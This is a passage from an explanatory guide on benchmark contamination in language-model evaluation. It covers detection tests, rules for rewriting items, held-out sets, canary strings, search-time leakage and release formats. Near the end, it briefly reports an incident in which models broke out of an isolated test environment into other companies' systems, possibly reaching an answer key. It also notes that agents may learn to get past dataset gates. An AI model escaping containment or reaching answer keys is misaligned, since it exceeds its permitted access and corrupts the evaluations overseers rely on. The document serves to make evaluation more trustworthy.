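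No test can prove that a model hasn't seen a benchmark when its training data are secret. Exposure may leave the model's outputs unchanged, in which case testing them can't detect it. Even when exposure changes the outputs, an outside tester needs examples that the model has definitely seen and others that it definitely hasn't to learn what the change looks like, and nobody outside the company can be certain of having both for a closed model. Combining several tests helps because they miss different types of contamination, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type. But even after several negative results, developers can say only that they found no evidence of contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are more reliable than any statistical test.

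### Dropping, rewriting and flagging items

Developers should choose their rules before they see any model's main scores. These would suit a benchmark with passages:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The question and answer appear together in an open corpus | Drop the item, or rewrite it with new entities and a new answer |
| A model answers the whole question closed-book in most of five runs | Rewrite it with invented entities |
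| A model still answers when the first entity is missing | Change the answer to one that is harder to guess |
| The first entity and the answer appear together in relevant documents | Replace at least one of them |
| A model knows single hops but not the whole answer | Keep the item and flag it for that model |
| A paired gap exceeds the gap on new items | Flag the model's score and report both versions |
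| No test finds anything | Keep the item and record "no evidence found" |

Rewriting a contaminated item is usually better than dropping it, because the items that models answer best from memory are often about well-known subjects, and removing them would leave a benchmark about obscure ones. Every rewritten item must pass the checks for unique answers and necessary hops again.

Screening with only one model can bias the benchmark against that model. If developers drop every item that Model A can answer from memory, Model B may still be able to answer some of the remaining items from memory. Developers should screen with several strong models from different companies and apply the same rule to all of them. If they can't, they should publish the scores before and after the removals.

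### A sample contamination statement

Angulo and colleagues recommend attaching the contamination record to each published score, because a model may find answers in one run and not in another. Their form gives each of the five types of contamination a status: controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An "unknown" should come with a reason, for example that nobody outside the company can check or that the developers didn't look. This seems sensible, but none of the 38 documents in their audit addressed all five types.

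A statement for an invented 400-item benchmark could read:

> This statement applies to Model A, which we tested in July 2026 without web search or other tools. We wrote the items between April and June 2026 from public encyclopedia articles, then replaced the real names with invented ones. We sent drafts only to services whose terms forbid training on them. Direct contamination is unknown because we cannot verify Model A's stated training cutoff of March 2026. We searched one open corpus for 8-word matches and similar texts, read every match, and dropped 12 draft items. We partly controlled derivative contamination, since Model A was probably trained on the source articles. Without passages, it answered 9% of the questions with real names and none with invented names. With passages, it scored 80% with real names and 70% with invented ones, a gap of 10 points (95% interval 6 to 14). On 400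 newly written items, renaming lowered the score by 4 points, so we cannot tell whether exposure contributed to the gap. We report the 70% as the main score. We did not control distributional contamination, and the questions have the same structure as those in MuSiQue, which is public. Temporal contamination does not apply because no answer depends on later events, and acquired contamination does not apply because the model had no tools. We found no evidence that Model A was trained on the released items, but our tests could have missed a small number of leaked items or exposure to answers alone.

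## What to publish and what to withhold

Other researchers need to read a benchmark's items to check them. Someone who sees the original Corran Bridge passages may notice that they contain only one year, a flaw that no table of scores would reveal. But once an item is published on the web, it may enter a model's training data, and a model with a search tool may find it during a test.

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists these levels of access: fully public, public without labels, open to researchers on certain terms, and closed. Withholding only the answers does little to protect multi-hop items that come with passages, because anyone with the passages can work out the answers. A company could have a strong model do this, then train on the results.

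The way companies select training data can make the exposure worse. Many run a classifier over web pages and keep only those it rates highly, and some classifiers rate benchmark questions very highly. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English models, estimates that keeping the top 5% of documents by one such classifier makes a leaked item about 20 times as likely to appear in a training batch. The Gaperon team's own classifier didn't have this effect.

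### A public sample and a held-out set

A common compromise is to publish some of the items and score models on the rest. *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, has a public subset of about 20%. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has three parts: a public validation set, a held-out test set for the leaderboard, and a reserve of 672 items to replace the test set if it leaks. The reserve is worth copying, since items written in a hurry after a leak might be easier or harder than the ones they replace.

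The main drawback of withholding items is that outsiders can't find the errors in them. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, attaches a hash to each test profile and describes how a third party can audit the private part without seeing it. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing one word of the text changes the code. If developers publish the hashes at release, they can't swap items later without detection. But a hash doesn't show whether a question has two right answers, so at least one outside reviewer should read the held-out items under a confidentiality agreement.

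Unlimited submissions also weaken a held-out set. *NitiBench+* cites an audit of the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which found that providers tested dozens of private variants and published the best. Suppose a company submits 20 equally good variants, and each score has a margin of error of ±4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be almost 4 points too high. Benchmark developers should limit submissions and publish every result.

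### Comparing the two parts

A gap between public and held-out scores is informative only if the two sets started out equally hard. Developers can group the items by subject, number of hops and type (complete chain, missing hop or false premise), then randomly divide each group between the sets. Items that share passages or invented entities have to stay in the same set. Otherwise, a public item might reveal that Mira Oste founded Halden Works when that fact is a hop in a held-out item.

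The next step is to run several models on both parts before release. No model has trained on either part yet, so any difference in scores must come from the items or from chance. In *NitiBench+*, the test-set scores of all 13 models were within 0.07 points of their scores on the full benchmark, although the full benchmark includes the test set, which makes close agreement more likely. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several skills, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from its public and private items, and the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97. *GIM* also found that the differences between the two estimates were small, which is more useful because the correlation would be just as high if every model did ten points better on the public items.

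The public and private parts of a benchmark can easily differ in difficulty by accident. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the public set of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, seemed easier than the private set. The possible reasons it gives are small samples, contamination, solutions tuned to the public examples, and uncalibrated difficulty. For a later version, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used only evaluation tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. This removes impossible tasks but doesn't make the sets equally difficult on average.

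Suppose the Corran Bridge benchmark has 300 public and 300 held-out items, and models average 2 points more on the public ones before release. A year later, a new model scores 84% on the public items and 76% on the held-out ones. Its gap is 8 points, 6 more than the original difference. With 300 items in each part, the margin of error on the gap is also about 6 points, so this is weak evidence that the model has seen the public items. It would be stronger if several new models from the same company had similar gaps and other companies' models did not. (For hallucination rates the gap runs the other way, because exposure should lower the rate on public items.)

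*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models' scores on the public tasks ranged from 0.8 points lower to 9.6 points higher than on the private ones. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. The paper treats these differences as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination. That seems right, because nearly every model did better on the public tasks, which may be easier, and there are too few models per company to conclude much from the differences between companies. Even careful matching of public and private tasks does not establish whether contamination caused a gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 models in which some public scores were up to 16 points higher than scores on matched private tasks, and warns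 that differences in difficulty could explain part of such a gap.

*NitiBench+* goes further and concludes that a new model has seen the validation set if it scores far higher there than on the test set. But a company could also produce this gap by choosing prompts and settings that work well on the public validation items, without training on them. The lack of a gap doesn't rule out contamination either, because training on the source articles or on thousands of similar questions could raise both scores equally, as could a leak of the test set.

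### Gates, encryption and canary strings

Developers can also make public files harder to collect automatically. One way is to gate the dataset, giving access only to users who register and accept terms that usually forbid sharing it. Another is to encrypt the file and publish the password beside it, since the aim is to stop automatic collection, not human readers. Both methods fail once one user uploads a readable copy. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found ungated copies of gated benchmarks that other users had put on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. They also expect that capable agents may learn to get past simple gates and encryption.

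A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that benchmark developers put in every file, so that companies can search their training data for it and delete the documents that contain it. This works only if every copy keeps the string, and Han and colleagues found that some uploaders had cut it out. A model that can reproduce the string may have been trained on the files. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), an early version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce BIG-bench's canary string. However, people also quote canary strings in discussions, so a model could learn one without seeing any test items.

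All this depends on companies filtering their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, scanned all the models' training data for items from 208 benchmarks, which is more than most developers document. But it removed the matches for only the 18 benchmarks on which it reported results. The scan looked for runs of eight matching tokens, so it would also miss paraphrases and translations. Filters like this are unlikely to give much protection to a new benchmark that few people use.

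### Replacing items

Replacing a benchmark regularly limits how long any leak matters. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that new items soon enter training data too, and that changing the test makes it hard to track progress. Developers can reduce the second problem by running a few older models on both versions to tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse model.

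Replacing items in a multi-hop benchmark takes a lot of work because every new item has to pass all the earlier checks. A program could easily rename the bridge, the company and the founder, but a model that had learned the pattern of the old items would still have an advantage.

### Leaks before release

Held-out items can leak before publication, because benchmark developers have to send them to a commercial model's provider to test the model, and the provider may store them. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain the data, but it still calls the set it sends them "semi-private" because some leakage remains possible. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a separate set of 120 fully private tasks for final competition scoring. Developers could keep a similar small set and use it only with models on their own computers, to help check whether the main held-out set has leaked.

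Annotators can also leak items. One who is struggling with the second passage might paste the whole item into a chatbot and ask whether Jon Pell founded the company. This may expose the item, and the label is no longer the annotator's own. The labelling guide should forbid this, and annotators should work in a tool that doesn't send text to outside services.

Code repositories can leak held-out items in less obvious ways. If a developer uploads the held-out file to a public repository and later deletes it, the file normally remains in the version history. Test files, error logs and saved model responses can also contain whole passages. It is safest to keep held-out items in a separate private store and never copy them into the code repository.

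### Leaks during testing

A model that can search the web may find an item's answer online even if it never trained on the item. In 2025, Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents, which retrieved copies with answers for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. That drop would lower the overall score by no more than about half a point, but the researchers counted only Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name, so they missed other copies.

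Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found a much larger problem on older medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi Deep Research retrieved both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). It got about 95% of these right, compared with 85% of the others. If the two groups were otherwise equally hard, the leaks added about 2.4 percentage points to its score.

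The paper's headline figure, inflation of up to 4%, is less convincing. It seems to come from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on those where its searches returned no suspicious addresses. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points to its score. The rest of the difference may be due to which questions were left out of the second figure.

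Wang and colleagues also found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. The system scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks can't have changed its score much. Visiting such pages could raise scores far more on a harder benchmark.

Invented entities make it easier for a model with web access to find the benchmark itself. If the benchmark is the only place on the web that mentions the invented Corran Bridge, a search for the bridge will lead straight to the test item. Developers should normally run such items without web access. To test search, they can supply a fixed collection of documents that contains the needed facts but no copy of the benchmark.

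Date filters on an ordinary search engine are a weaker solution. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested forecasting questions with searches restricted to pages dated before the outcome. At least one retrieved page still directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, partly because publishers update old pages.

Angulo and colleagues want a contamination record attached to each score. To produce it, whoever runs the test has to note whether the model had network access and check its queries and the pages it opened. Blocking the network can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of an isolated test environment and into other companies' systems, although accounts differ on whether the breach reached an answer key. The answers should therefore be kept on a machine that the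 test environment has no access to.

### Two proposals for releasing items

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that average scores hide faulty items, so researchers should normally publish each item with the test conditions and every model's response and score. Its archive, OpenEval, already has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

One of its analyses shows a pattern that average scores can hide. An older test of simple deduction asks which animal another animal is afraid of. The researchers grouped 1,000 of its items by the pattern of models' scores, and the groups matched the correct answers almost exactly, with "wolf" items in one group and "sheep" items in another. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name. In a multi-hop benchmark, models' scores on each item could reveal an item that strong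 models fail and weak ones pass, which is often a sign of a wrong gold chain.

The strongest objection to publishing benchmark items is that it makes contamination more likely. The paper argues that companies can filter the items they know about out of their training data, and that outsiders can check whether they did. This is only partly convincing, given how few benchmarks the K2-Horizon team filtered. The paper also accepts held-out sets, access for verified researchers, and delayed release as safeguards, though it says nobody has yet shown how well they work in practice.

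Al-Lawati and colleagues instead propose releasing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model processes a text, it stores intermediate numbers so that it doesn't have to process the text again for each new word it generates. The benchmark would publish these numbers in place of the question, with the answer in plain text. Other models would need a mathematical translation of the numbers, because each model has its own internal format.

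The paper discusses attacks that recover the text from the stored numbers, and reports that they work much less well on many newer models. But a user could probably get the question more simply by asking the model to repeat it, since the method is supposed to make the model respond as if it had read the question. A company could also calculate how likely the model is to give the right answer and train it to make that answer more likely. The format would probably prevent accidental collection, but not deliberate cheating.

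It also works poorly for this kind of benchmark. Annotators and judges need readable passages to check each hop, and a published response that includes "Halden Works built the Corran Bridge" reveals part of the item anyway.

The two proposals conflict over whether outsiders should be able to read the items, but a benchmark can use each for a different part. The developers could publish complete item-level data for the public part. For the held-out part, they could publish only each item's number of hops and its scores, and try the encoded format if it proves secure. They could release the readable text when they retire the held-out set.

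### What the release should contain

| Part of the release | Contents |
|---|---|
| Labelling guide | The final wording, the date the developers froze it, and earlier versions |
| Individual labels | Each annotator's label and reason for every public step, under a pseudonym, with the adjudicated label |
| Agreement | The counts, the coefficient chosen in advance and its 95% interval, for hops and for chains |
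| Judge | The full prompt, exact model version and settings, with sensitivity and specificity |
| Contamination statement | What the developers checked before release, and a form to complete for each new score |
| Known errors | The affected item, the fault, the date someone found it, and its effect on scores |
| Version number | A new number whenever an item, label or scoring rule changes |
| Retirement conditions | The events that will make the developers replace the held-out set or withdraw the benchmark |

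Annotators' reasons for held-out items should stay private along with the items, since a note such as "Passage 2 names Mira Oste" reveals a hop. The developers should also save every model response so that they can rescore old models without rerunning them if they later correct a label or reference answer.

The developers should set the retirement conditions before release, when they have no results they want to protect. One condition is that held-out text appears on a public page. Another is that the best models make so few errors that the labels are no longer accurate enough to rank them. In the earlier example, about 8% of sound four-hop chains were wrongly flagged, so two models with measured rates of 9% and 10% may both be nearly faultless. At that point, the developers should stop ranking the leading models and publish the held-out items in full, so that others can compare them with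 the original hashes and check the old scores.
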